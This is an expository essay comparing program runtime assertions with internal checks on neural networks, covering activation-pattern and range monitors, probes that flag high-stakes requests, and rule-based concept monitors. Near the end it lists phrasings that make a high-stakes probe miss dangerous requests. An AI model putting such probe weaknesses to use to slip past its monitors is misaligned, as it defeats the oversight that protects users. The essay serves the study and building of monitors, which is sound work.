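# Runtime assertion checking as a guide to checking the internals of deployed neural networks

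## What is a runtime assertion, and what could one check inside a neural network?

A runtime assertion is a condition that a programmer expects always to be true and that the computer checks while the program runs. The condition is about the program's state, which is the values its variables hold at a given moment. If the condition is false, something in the program is wrong, and the computer can stop, write a report or raise an alarm near where the error began. Programmers have found errors this way for decades and have learned much about which conditions to state, where to test them and what to do when one fails.

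Engineers now put similar checks inside neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and much other current AI. Such a check reads numbers from inside the network while it handles a request and tests, say, whether the network represents the request as dangerous. Programmers don't declare a variable for this information. Training produces a pattern of numbers that carries it, and someone has to find that pattern afterwards. Habits formed on declared variables may therefore not carry over to neural networks, and judging whether they do requires a fairly exact idea of what an assertion is.

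### A program that divides

The classic example is a program for dividing whole numbers. Tony Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, chose a simple and slow method: to divide x by y, subtract y from x again and again, and count the subtractions. The variable r holds what is left of x, and q holds the count. With assertions added, the program looks like this:

```
assert y > 0                        precondition
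r := x;  q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    assert x = r + y·q              loop invariant
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
end
assert x = r + y·q  and  r < y      final assertion
```

An invariant is a condition that should hold at every point of a stated kind in a program. For example, a loop can divide 17 by 5 by repeatedly subtracting 5 from r and adding 1 to q. The pair (r, q) starts at (17, 0) and moves through (12, 1) and (7, 2) to (2, 3), where the loop stops because 2 is less than 5. The loop invariant is that r + 5q equals 17 at the start of each pass and just after the last one. This condition can be false partway through a pass without anything being wrong. In the first pass, r + 5q is 12 after the program subtracts 5 from r and before it adds 1 to q.

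The precondition must hold before the program starts. If y were 0, the loop would subtract 0 forever. The invariant would hold on every pass and the program would never reach the final assertion, so only the precondition check could fail. Hoare's original left the precondition out because his theorem described the result only for runs that finish. In *Euclidean division*, Filliâtre adds it in a version for Why3, a tool for proving programs correct, and also names r as a quantity that must shrink on every pass.

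### One run, or all of them

Hoare used such conditions in proofs about programs. Suppose the invariant x = r + y·q holds at the start of a pass and y ≤ r, so the pass runs. Then x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1) also holds, and r − y and q + 1 are the new values of r and q. The invariant therefore still holds after the pass, and after any number of passes. The loop ends when y ≤ r is false, so at that point r < y. The proof covers every pair of inputs without running the program. The hard part is finding the invariant, a step that Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, call essential for the proof to succeed.

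Evaluating the same assertions during a run establishes much less. If the programmer types y < r in the loop instead of y ≤ r, the program behaves exactly as before on 17 and 5, and every assertion passes. On 15 and 5 it stops one subtraction early, with r = 5 and q = 2. The invariant still holds, since 5 + 5·2 is 15, but r < y is false, so the final assertion fails. The mistake shows only when y divides x exactly. If no run uses such a pair, every assertion passes even though the program is wrong. If the programmer had written only the invariant, it would pass even on 15 and 5.

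Runtime verification extends this idea from single moments to a running system's whole sequence of states or events, which it checks against a formal property. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace (the record of a run so far) and yields a verdict. It contrasts runtime verification with model checking, which examines all possible executions of a model of the system. Model checking has to establish that one set of sequences lies inside another, while monitoring only has to decide whether a single sequence belongs to a set. Monitoring therefore often takes less computation, and it can be used when no model of the system exists.

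A monitor observes only the beginning of a run, so it needs a third verdict besides true and false. Leucker and Schallhart give the example of a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its start-up function. The verdict becomes permanently false if the bad event comes first, or permanently true if the start-up call does. Until one of them happens, the verdict is "inconclusive". They argue that a monitor should not return true or false while some continuation of the run could still overturn that verdict.

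A monitor is also limited by what it can observe, because it can detect a fault only if the fault affects something it reads. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a system that emits the same visible signal forever, whether or not a hidden error has occurred. No monitor can detect that error. If the system instead always emits a different signal at some point after an error, the error becomes detectable, though possibly after a very long wait.

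### Contracts, and who is at fault

When one part of a program calls another, assertions also show which part has the bug. A contract consists of a precondition that the caller must satisfy and a postcondition that the called component must then satisfy. The final assertion of the division program is a postcondition. Bertrand Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) gives the example of a Paris courier. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation to the customer if the parcel weighs 10 kilograms. Similarly, in software, a false precondition means the caller has a bug, while a false postcondition means the component does.

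Two consequences of this view matter for neural networks. First, Meyer says assertions should not be used to handle special but expected cases. If a routine should cope with an empty input, the programmer writes an ordinary "if" statement. Asserting that the input is not empty means that an empty input is somebody's error. Second, Meyer opposes testing everything everywhere "just in case". Either the caller or the component should be responsible for each condition, but not both, because redundant tests add code that can go wrong.

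### From Turing's talk to Microsoft Office

The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In a 1949 talk at Cambridge, Alan Turing proposed that programmers make definite assertions that someone else could check one by one. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces the text, in which Turing compares this to checking a long addition, where a checker who has the total of each column can take the columns one at a time. In 1967 Robert Floyd turned the idea into a formal method for flowcharts, with an invariant in every loop, and two years later Hoare extended it to program text. Meyer made preconditions and postconditions part of a programming language, Eiffel. Yet Rosenblum (1995), in *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, still found little widespread use of assertions. Runtime verification took shape shortly afterwards, partly through a project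 that ran from 1997 to 2002, which Kannan, Kim and colleagues describe in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*. The field held its first workshop in 2001.

Hoare had expected industry to adopt assertions as a means of proof. When he joined Microsoft after retiring from his university post in 1999, he found more than a quarter of a million assertions in the code for the Office programs, used mainly to decide whether a program had failed a test. Large test suites ran overnight unattended. When an assertion failed, the computer saved the program's state for a programmer to examine in the morning. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) says this surprised him and that he had made a basic mistake in setting proof against testing, since each supports the other. So the best-known success of assertions came from a modest use, showing programmers where to look, on inputs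 they had chosen, before customers had the product. Some assertions stayed in the product after release and others were removed.

A recent definition of an assertion includes whether it runs at all. The committee that maintains the programming language C++ voted contract assertions into the draft of its next standard in February 2025, after more than two decades of attempts. It completed the technical work on that standard, C++26, in March 2026, with a final international ballot to follow (Sutter, 2026, *C++26 is done!*). After several national bodies objected to the feature, Doumler, Berne and colleagues (2025) replied in *C++26 Contract Assertions, Reasserted*, which sets out three traits that define a contract assertion.

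A runtime assertion is redundant to the correctness of the program. The division program still divides correctly without its assertions, which only reveal when it doesn't. Each assertion can be checked independently, so a program can evaluate one and skip its neighbour. An assertion's evaluation semantics, which determine whether it runs and what happens if it is false, lie outside the source code, typically in an option chosen when building the program. The same assertion may therefore do nothing in one build and halt the program in another.

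Critics of the proposal wanted a way to guarantee in the code that a given check always runs. Doumler and colleagues answer that this is a separate need, which arises when a program must not continue after a violation, and that an ordinary "if" statement already meets it. They leave room for assertions that nobody can switch off, as a later extension. Still, the distinction is useful. If a system is safe only because a certain check runs, that check is part of how the system works, and by this definition it is not an assertion.

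### What there is to check in a network

A language model, the kind of neural network behind an AI assistant, processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses arithmetic to recompute every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of the tokens before it. Training sets the multipliers in this arithmetic. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each token that might come next.

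An activation is a number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes at one layer for one input or token. For a 500-token request, a model with 40 layers and 4,000 numbers per vector computes 20,000 vectors, or 80 million numbers, before it starts to answer.

Some checks inside a neural network are ordinary assertions. The code that runs a network stores its numbers in arrays called tensors, and a programmer can assert that a tensor has the expected shape or contains no invalid values, such as the result of dividing zero by zero. These conditions involve quantities that somebody declared and understands.

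*Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) took this approach much further with DL Contract, a system that adds 15 contracts to Keras, a widely used library for building and training networks. One precondition of the training routine is that the input data span a range of no more than 2.0. A program that feeds in raw image brightness, which runs from 0 to 255, violates this precondition, and the programmer receives a message suggesting division by 255. Other contracts require that the last layer use a suitable function for the task, or that the measure of error match the type of problem. These mistakes rarely crash the program. In one example, a program for recognising handwritten digits contained three of them and reached 9.78% accuracy on its training data, compared with about 99% for a correct version.

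The contracts caught 259 of 272 faulty programs. They also raised false alarms on 18 of 257 correct ones, about 7%, which Ahmed and colleagues attributed to randomness in training. This is plausible for a contract such as the one against overfitting, the fault in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on others. That contract fails if, from one round of training to the next, error rises on held-back data but not on the training data, which can happen by chance in a healthy network. Randomness can't cause a similar false alarm for r < y. Checking the contracts added around 15% to the running time, and developers can switch it off in production.

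Even so, every variable in DL Contract has a name and a meaning that a person gave it. The checks discussed here concern a learned internal variable, which is a quantity that training produced and no programmer declared, and which someone reads from activations using a fitted or chosen rule. A programmer decided that the model should have 40 layers, but nobody decided what the 1,203rd number at layer 17 should represent, or whether it should represent anything by itself. In the project that Kannan and colleagues describe, the designers faced a milder version of this problem, because they had to connect low-level variables to the high-level events that a property mentions. They relied on the programmer, who knew the program intimately, to say which values of which variables amounted to which event. Bollig's monitor could not see the fault, whereas all 80 million numbers here can be inspected,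 but no programmer knows the network well enough to say what they mean.

A probe is the usual substitute. It is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, with the help of examples that people have labelled. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in an activation vector *a* by a weight of its own, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

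score = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

An internal check is a rule that passes or fails a network's activations while the network is in use. If the rule uses a probe, it needs a threshold, and the check raises an alarm when the probe's score is above it.

### The assistant with a reviewer

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions from the public. Its policy is that a high-stakes request, one where a bad answer could cost somebody their health, savings or liberty, must go to a reviewer before the answer goes out. Ordinary code does the routing, by topic and by keyword, and sometimes misses a case. The company therefore adds an internal check at the exit. When an answer is ready, a probe reads the activations that the request produced, and the check tests this condition:

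if the probe's score is above the threshold, then a reviewer has seen the request.

If the condition is false, the software raises an alarm and withholds the answer. Under this policy, the software must not answer a high-stakes request before review. As a property of event sequences, the policy has the same form as Leucker and Schallhart's rule about the start-up function.

The condition combines a declared variable with a definite value, whether a reviewer has seen the request, and a learned internal variable, whether the request is high-stakes. The check can miss a dangerous request because the network may fail to represent it as dangerous, or may do so in a way that the probe does not pick up. When r < y fails in the division program, the value of r is not in doubt. When the assistant's check fails, either the routing code missed a case or the probe misread a harmless request, and the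 alarm alone is not enough to tell which.

The routing code also makes this check an assertion in the sense of the C++ definition, because the check would be redundant if the routing code were perfect. If a company dropped the routing code and let the probe alone decide what goes to review, the check would be Meyer's "if" statement instead, since a high-stakes request is an expected case, not a bug. The arithmetic would be identical, but a case the probe missed would go straight to the customer because nothing else would catch it.

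The check can be wrong, so it needs a record of how often it is. It passes any request that a reviewer has already seen, whatever the score, so the record covers only answers about to leave without review. A real violation is a case where the request was actually high-stakes. The detection rate is the share of real violations that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that do. Both rates depend on the alarm unit, which is the unit for which each alarm is counted and handled. Here that is a request, though it could be a single token or a whole task of many steps.

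In an invented example, a check scores seven requests. The three violations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four acceptable requests score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three violations and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also stops one of the four acceptable requests. No threshold gets everything right, because one acceptable request (0.6) scores higher than one violation (0.4).

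The usual summary of a probe's quality, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a check scores a random violation above a random acceptable case. The seven requests make 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the violation has the higher score in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Coin-flipping would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A high AUROC means that good thresholds may exist, but the company cannot work out from it which one to choose or how many alarms its reviewers will face on a working day. The AUROC also may not hold for new traffic. If customers start writing in another language, or about matters absent from the labelled examples, the data the check is used on will differ from the data it was built on. This is called distribution shift, and all three figures need measuring again when it happens.

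## How are checks inferred from activations recorded in advance?

Writing an invariant by hand requires understanding the program, and nobody understands a trained network well enough to write many. Software engineers had already faced this problem with undocumented programs. They ran the program many times, recorded the values of its variables and looked for conditions that were never false. The same method works on activations, which a computer can record as easily as declared variables. From 2018 onwards, researchers used it to build internal checks, mostly for image classifiers. These checks have a fault that software engineers already knew well from using the method on programs.

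### Likely invariants

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) introduced the method and led to a tool called Daikon. Daikon starts with a fixed list of forms that a condition can take. For example, a variable might be constant, never zero, always within a range a ≤ x ≤ b, or a linear function of another variable (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*). Daikon fills in these forms with the program's own variables and tests each candidate against the recorded values. It reports the candidates that have been tested against enough values without being contradicted (Ernst, 2001).

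Suppose someone runs the division program on 17 and 5, on 23 and 4, and on a hundred other pairs, always dividing a larger number by a smaller one. At the end of every run, r < y and q ≥ 1 both hold, so Daikon can report both. But q ≥ 1 holds only because no test divided a smaller number by a larger one. On 3 and 5 the program correctly gives 0 with remainder 3, and an assertion that q ≥ 1 would fail. The 1999 paper warns that the inferred invariants will be less accurate if the tests are poor or leave cases out.

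Ernst's *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* describes how Daikon filters out conditions that may hold only by coincidence. Suppose a variable is equally likely to have any of 100 values, one of which is 0. The chance that ten recorded values include no 0 is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so "never zero" is not yet worth reporting. After 500 values the chance is 0.7%, and the condition is worth reporting. This kind of test doesn't help with q ≥ 1, though. If every tester puts the larger number first, a thousand more runs will make the false condition look more reliable.

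A programmer who reads "q ≥ 1" in Daikon's output can see that it is wrong and delete it, but nobody can tell by reading a range for the 1,203rd activation in layer 17 whether it is wrong.

### Patterns of on and off

A neuron computes one of the numbers in a network layer. In many networks, it replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU, so a neuron can be described as on if its output is positive and off if it is zero. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used these on/off patterns to build a check for image classifiers, networks that compute a score for each possible class and choose the class with the highest score. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and stored the pattern of one layer near the output for each correctly classified image, keeping a separate set for each class.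 If the network later classifies a new image as a 7, for example, the check searches the set for 7 and raises an alarm if it finds neither the new image's pattern nor a close one.

The measure of closeness is Hamming distance, the number of neurons on which two patterns differ. Take a layer of only three neurons, and suppose the set for some class contains 101 and 100. If the check allows a distance of 1, the eight possible patterns fare as follows:

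| New pattern | Distance from 101 | Distance from 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1 | pass |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | pass |
| 001 | 1 | 2 | pass |
| 111 | 1 | 2 | pass |
| 000 | 2 | 1 | pass |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | pass |
| 011 | 2 | 3 | alarm |
| 010 | 3 | 2 | alarm |

Both stored patterns have the first neuron on and the second off, which is the kind of condition Daikon looks for. Allowing a distance of 1 weakens this condition, so that at least one of its two parts must hold. Allowing a distance of 2 would accept all eight patterns, so the check could never fail.

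Cheng and colleagues tried several distances on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, watching a layer of 40 neurons. Their network misread 1.19% of the images they held back for validation. They give the share of images that raised an alarm and the share of those alarms that were errors, from which one can work out the detection and false-alarm rates. Per 10,000 images, 119 of them misread, the results are:

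| Allowed distance | Alarms | Misread images among them | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues point out that an alarm from this check always means the pattern is unlike anything in the store. They expect this to make the check easier to certify for use in cars. But the network can still be right when an input is unlike the training data. At distance 2, it had read the digit correctly in 41 of the 60 cases that raised an alarm.

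They also built a check for one traffic sign, the stop sign. The share of its alarms raised on misclassified images rose from 10% at distance 0 to 55% at distance 3. However, all the percentages they give for this check fit a sample of 240 images, in which 11 would have raised an alarm at distance 3 and 6 of those would have been misclassified. So few alarms are weak evidence of an improvement.

### Boxes

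An on/off pattern leaves out how large each output was. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records the smallest and largest output of every neuron in a layer, again separately for each class. This is Daikon's a ≤ x ≤ b applied to activations, and the ranges of all the neurons together form a box. In the paper's example, a layer has two neurons, and over the five training inputs of one class, the first neuron's outputs lie between 0 and 0.04 and the second's between 0.27 and 0.39. A new input that produces (0.02, 0.35) passes, and one that produces (0.10, 0.35) raises an alarm.

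A single box can hold a lot of empty space if the recorded activations fall into separate groups. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the activations into clusters and put a box around each one. In a five-point example from *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021), two small boxes together have an eighth of the area of the single large one, which leaves far less space where a stray input would go unnoticed.

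The main violation that *Outside the Box* looks for is an image of a class that the network wasn't trained on. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4, for example, will misclassify any 7. To create such cases, *Outside the Box* trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested them on all the classes. Checking 10,000 digits with the boxes took 2 seconds for four layers, while the on/off method took 17 seconds for one layer and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. In a test with five known digits and five unknown ones, enlarging every box by 9% removed all the false alarms.

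When Henzinger and colleagues also used the test images of the known classes to build the boxes, the false alarms necessarily disappeared, but detection of unfamiliar images often barely changed. So the false alarms had occurred because the boxes were too small, having been built from too little data, and few unfamiliar images fell in the parts that had been missing.

Wu and colleagues extended the method with a second set of boxes, around the activations of images the network had misclassified. If an activation falls into both kinds of box, the monitor reports "uncertain". They built 480 such monitors for handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Few familiar digits raised a false alarm, but many pictures of clothing passed because the boxes were too coarse. Drawing the boxes around smaller clusters of activations caught more of them. But if each box surrounds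 a single recorded activation, the check passes only activations identical to recorded ones.

### Why ranges scale badly

Some of these false alarms are a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose an engineer records one neuron's output on N acceptable inputs and uses the largest as the upper bound. Then one more acceptable input arrives. Assume that the N + 1 inputs are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Each of the N + 1 outputs then has the same chance of being the largest. If there are no ties, the new output is the largest, and so breaks the bound, with probability

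1 / (N + 1).

Ties can only lower this figure. The shape of the neuron's distribution doesn't matter, and the same argument applies to the lower bound.

For one neuron this is harmless. With N = 10,000, about one acceptable input in 10,000 breaks the upper bound. But a layer of 4,096 neurons has 8,192 bounds, and expected numbers add up even when the neurons are related to each other. The expected number of violations per acceptable input is therefore

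2 × 4,096 / 10,001 ≈ 0.82.

This number is also an upper limit on the chance that an acceptable input breaks at least one bound. Each input that breaks a bound adds at least 1 to the count, so if more than 82% of acceptable inputs did, the average count would be above 0.82. The true chance may be much lower. If the neurons were independent, it would be about 56%. If all the maxima always broke together, and all the minima likewise, it would be only 2 in 10,001, with 4,096 violations each time. ReLU can also lower the expected number of violations, because an output can't fall below a recorded minimum of zero. If every neuron output zero at least once during recording, only the upper bounds can break, and the expected number drops to 0.41.

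Still, an engineer who doesn't know how the violations bunch together needs about 819,000 recordings for this layer to be sure that at most 1% of acceptable inputs raise an alarm. Dividing the data by class raises the expected number of violations, because each class has fewer recordings. MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images per digit, so one box per digit on a 40-neuron layer gives an expected 80 / 6,001, or 0.013, violations per image. The traffic sign data that Henzinger and colleagues used has fewer than 1,000 images per class, and the layer has 84 neurons, which gives at least 168 / 1,001, or 0.17. For the traffic signs, they had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

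Language models increase the count further because they compute a vector for every token. If the 10,000 recordings are of tokens and a request has 500 tokens, the expected number of violations at one 4,096-number layer is about 410 per request. A check that raised an alarm for each broken range would be useless. A usable check would need a threshold on how many ranges break, or by how much, and that threshold would also have to come from data.

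### Room for small disturbances

Exchangeability is an optimistic assumption, even in a laboratory. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, applied these checks to a network that turned images into a path for a vehicle to follow on an indoor race track. Slight changes in the light during the day set off false alarms. Cheng gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate too high for automated driving.

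The remedy was to calculate how far to enlarge the boxes instead of finding it by trial and error. For each training image, an algorithm computes the lowest and highest output each watched neuron could have if every number in the image changed by up to a small amount Δ. The box must contain all of these intervals, not just the recorded outputs, so no image within Δ of a training image can raise an alarm. In the on/off version, a neuron whose interval includes zero may be either on or off. In the three-neuron example, a training image with pattern 101 would add both 101 and 100 to the store if the third neuron's interval included zero.

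The false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the check detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before. With a camera taking 30 images a second, it would still produce a false alarm about every 27 seconds on average. The guarantee covers when the check will stay silent but not what it will detect, and Cheng found that some versions with no false alarms gave few warnings of any kind.

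### Rules with a consequence

Patterns and boxes describe a layer's usual activations. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) looked for conditions on neurons that imply a property of the network's output. For example, if certain neurons are on and certain others are off, then the output is the class "5". In contract terms, the pattern of neurons is an inferred precondition and the property of the output is a postcondition.

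The current version of this work is a tool called *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025). It runs the network on a set of inputs, records the activations at a layer and notes whether each output has the property. From these records it trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether a certain neuron's output is above 2.5. A path through the tree becomes a rule if all the recorded inputs that follow it have the same result for the property. The user can then test the rule on fresh data or pass it to Marabou, a program that tries to prove statements about neural networks.

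Daikon's records cannot provide such a proof. For one network that reads digits, Prophecy found a rule for "5" that covered 4,332 training images, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds for every input in a box around those images, including unrecorded ones. But the rule comes close to restating the network's answer, because it is about the last layer, which has one neuron for each of the ten digits. A rule for "2" one layer earlier was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had shown that inputs in the corresponding box could not be classified as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but it had run out of time on the other three digits.

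Even a complete proof that the network will answer "5" can't show that the picture is of a 5, because nobody has a formal definition of such a picture. There is also little reason to test a rule at runtime once Marabou has proved it, because it can't fail within the box. Prophecy therefore learns a different kind of rule for runtime use, meant to predict from the activations whether the answer is correct. It takes a vote across several layers and returns "uncertain" if there is a tie.

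### Layers that disagree

SelfChecker, described in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021), also takes a vote, but on which class is the right answer. It uses the training data to estimate, for each layer and class, how densely that class's activations are distributed. When a new image arrives, it finds the class at each layer whose training activations are densest around the image's activations. It raises an alarm if most of the chosen layers indicate a class other than the network's answer.

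In one example, the network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. Its three hidden layers indicate 1, 6 and 6, so two of the three disagree with the output and the check correctly raises an alarm. For a handwritten 3 that the network classifies correctly, the layers indicate 3, 3 and 2, and the image passes. The check resembles Daikon's relations between variables more than its ranges, because it tests whether different parts of one computation agree.

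Some layers are misleading, so SelfChecker tries every combination of layers on held-out data and keeps the best one for each class. A network with 8 layers has 255 combinations, and one with 20 has over a million. Across ten pairings of a network and an image dataset, SelfChecker detected an average of 60.56% of wrong answers and raised false alarms on an average of 2.04% of correct ones. Detection ranged from 42% to 84%. The 84% came from a network that was right only two-thirds of the time, and SelfChecker raised false alarms on 6.6% of that network's correct answers.

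Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, repeated one of these experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They detected 63.99% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 2.97%, close to the original result. On the same photographs, Prophecy detected 4.89% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 2.29%. Pinconschi and colleagues suspected that Prophecy had too few failures to learn from, since the network made few mistakes on its training data. When they balanced the correct and incorrect examples, detection rose to 73.96%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 17.88% and almost half of all alarms were false.

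In the newest of these experiments, Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to a much larger model, CLIP, which matches images with captions. They used pictures of cars and trucks, and recorded 263,168 numbers for each of 497 images, 97 of which CLIP had misclassified. The best rule for recognising a wrong answer used only three of those numbers and made no mistakes on the training images. On the test images, it flagged 8% of the wrong answers, and only 36% of the images it flagged were misclassified. The best rule for recognising a correct answer was right 67% of the time on the test images.

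The reported percentages fit a test set of 149 images, of which CLIP had classified 100 correctly, so calling every answer correct would also have been right 67% of the time. On these figures, the rules captured almost nothing that carried over to new images, though Gopinath and colleagues say they show potential. With about 750 recorded numbers for every training image, a decision tree can nearly always find a few that happen to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Daikon's statistical test is meant to filter out the same kind of coincidence, on a far smaller scale.

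### Faults in the hardware

Range checks can also detect hardware errors, and most of these difficulties are smaller there. A stray particle or a failing circuit can flip a bit in a computer's memory while a network is running. In the common 32-bit format for numbers, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes 0.75 by less than a ten-millionth. A range check catches the first error but misses the second, which rarely affects the network's answer.

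Ranger, a technique from 2021, checks each layer's outputs against a range that engineers recorded beforehand on training data. If a value falls outside the range, Ranger replaces it with the nearest bound and the network continues. The result still isn't exactly what fault-free hardware would have computed, but networks tolerate moderate errors well, so the final answer is often the same.

The comparison with assertions is closest for hardware faults, because there is a true reference. An experimenter can run the same input with and without a deliberate fault, and any difference is due to the fault. Nobody has to label anything or decide what counts as unfamiliar. The check concerns only whether the machine carried out the arithmetic that people specified, even though they never specified what the numbers mean. A network that reads a 7 as a 1 on sound hardware therefore doesn't violate it.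 The check is also redundant in the sense of the C++ definition, because on sound hardware an engineer could remove it and get the same answers, except when an acceptable value lies outside the recorded range.

Using one range for a whole layer keeps that exception rare. With 40 layers, two bounds each and 10,000 recorded inputs, the expected number of violations is 80 / 10,001, or 0.008 per acceptable input, about a hundredth of the figure for separate ranges on 4,096 neurons. However, a faulty value can pass if it is far too large for its own neuron but ordinary for the layer. To catch such values, some of Ranger's successors set a range for every neuron, which causes more false alarms. A false alarm does little harm here, because if an acceptable output is slightly above the recorded maximum, Ranger lowers it slightly and the network will usually give the same answer.

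## How can a check refer to a concept that nobody declared as a variable?

A range check can catch faulty hardware even if nobody knows what the numbers in a network mean. The check for the assistant with a reviewer must also identify high-stakes requests, and no number in the network is labeled "high-stakes". Hoare addressed a similar problem for software in the early 1970s, when he worked out how a condition can refer to something that the computer never stores directly.

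### The abstraction invariant

His example was virtual memory, a system that makes a small main memory and a disk behave like one large memory. Programs read and write the large memory, but it doesn't exist in the machine. Some blocks of it, called pages, sit in main memory, the rest sit on disk, and a table records where each page is. Suppose a page holds 1,000 words, so that word 5,012 of the large memory is word 12 of page 5. Then:

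```
large[5012] = main[2012]         if the table puts page 5 at 2000 in main memory
large[5012] = disk[page 5, 12]   if the table puts page 5 on disk
```

A condition of this kind, stated for every word, is an abstraction invariant. It connects an abstract variable (the large memory) to its concrete storage. Every operation can rely on it at the start and must make it true again by the end. If the system loads page 8 over page 5 without updating the table, the invariant becomes false, and a program that tries to read word 5,012 gets a word from page 8.

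With the invariant, a programmer can assert something about the large memory, such as that word 5,012 is positive, and the computer can test that assertion on the actual storage. The programmer designed the storage to fit the invariant, so they can also prove that the code preserves it.

A probe plays the same role in a network. The abstract variable is whether the request is high-stakes, the storage is the activations, and the link between them is the probe's weighted sum. But training arranged the storage, and whoever wants the link has to estimate it from labelled examples. The link can therefore be wrong even when the rest of the check is right.

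### Estimating the link

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built the kind of probe the assistant needs. They count an interaction as high-stakes if the text indicates that it might lead to significant harm. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, generated the training examples. When they prompted it directly for examples, it overused particular words, which a probe could have learned instead of the concept. So they had it generate situations first, and then write requests for each one in various tones, lengths, languages and styles.

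GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each request, and its own confidence, from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues dropped requests with stakes rated 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". Then they ran the rest through Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and recorded its activations at layer 31 of 80.

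Fitting the simplest kind of probe starts with all the weights at zero, so every request scores 0.5. The procedure takes one example at a time and compares the score with the label *y*, which is 1 for high-stakes and 0 for low-stakes. It then adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b*:

*w* ← *w* + η (*y* − score) *a*
*b* ← *b* + η (*y* − score)

Here *a* is the activation vector and η is a small step size. Suppose a high-stakes request has activations (2, −1) and the step size is 0.1. Its score is 0.5 but should be 1, so *w* becomes (0.1, −0.05) and *b* becomes 0.05. The request now scores σ(0.30), or 0.57. After many passes through the examples, the weights separate the two groups about as well as a weighted sum can. McKenzie and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this procedure, and their preferred probe also learned how much each token should count.

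They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health and attempts to make a model misbehave. The average AUROC was above 0.91, even though the probes had been fitted only to text generated by GPT-4o. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor detected 55%.

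The AUROC is good evidence that the link holds for other kinds of text. It is weaker evidence that the probe tracks high stakes as most people understand them, because GPT-4o labelled the test data too. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may have learned only GPT-4o's interpretation. They had people label some of the requests, and these people agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than with each other. But the test data excludes ambiguous requests, which a company's traffic would include.

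Some hand-written requests exposed errors in the link. The probe flagged a question about whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency". A phrase such as "responsible money laundering" could also cause an error, and a dangerous request scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary.

### Rules over several concepts

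"High-stakes" is a broad concept for one weighted sum to capture. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) divides such concepts into smaller ones and combines them by logical rules. The smaller concepts are 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation. GPT-4.1 wrote short sample texts for each element, and the monitored model was told to revise each text while thinking about that element. Rozenfeld and colleagues recorded the model's activations during the revision and trained a small network on them to estimate, for each new token, the probability that each element is present.

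The rules are short enough to read. Three of the nine, in words, are:

```
SQL injection:  crafting a database query AND incorrect query syntax
tax scam:       threatening AND taxation
phishing:       creating content AND (telling someone to click
                OR telling someone to provide something
                OR personal information)
```

If a rule becomes true, the software can stop the model or replace its answer. Each rule is the negation of an invariant, such as "no conversation should contain both a threat and a discussion of tax." Anyone can edit a rule without retraining the detectors, as long as the elements it needs exist.

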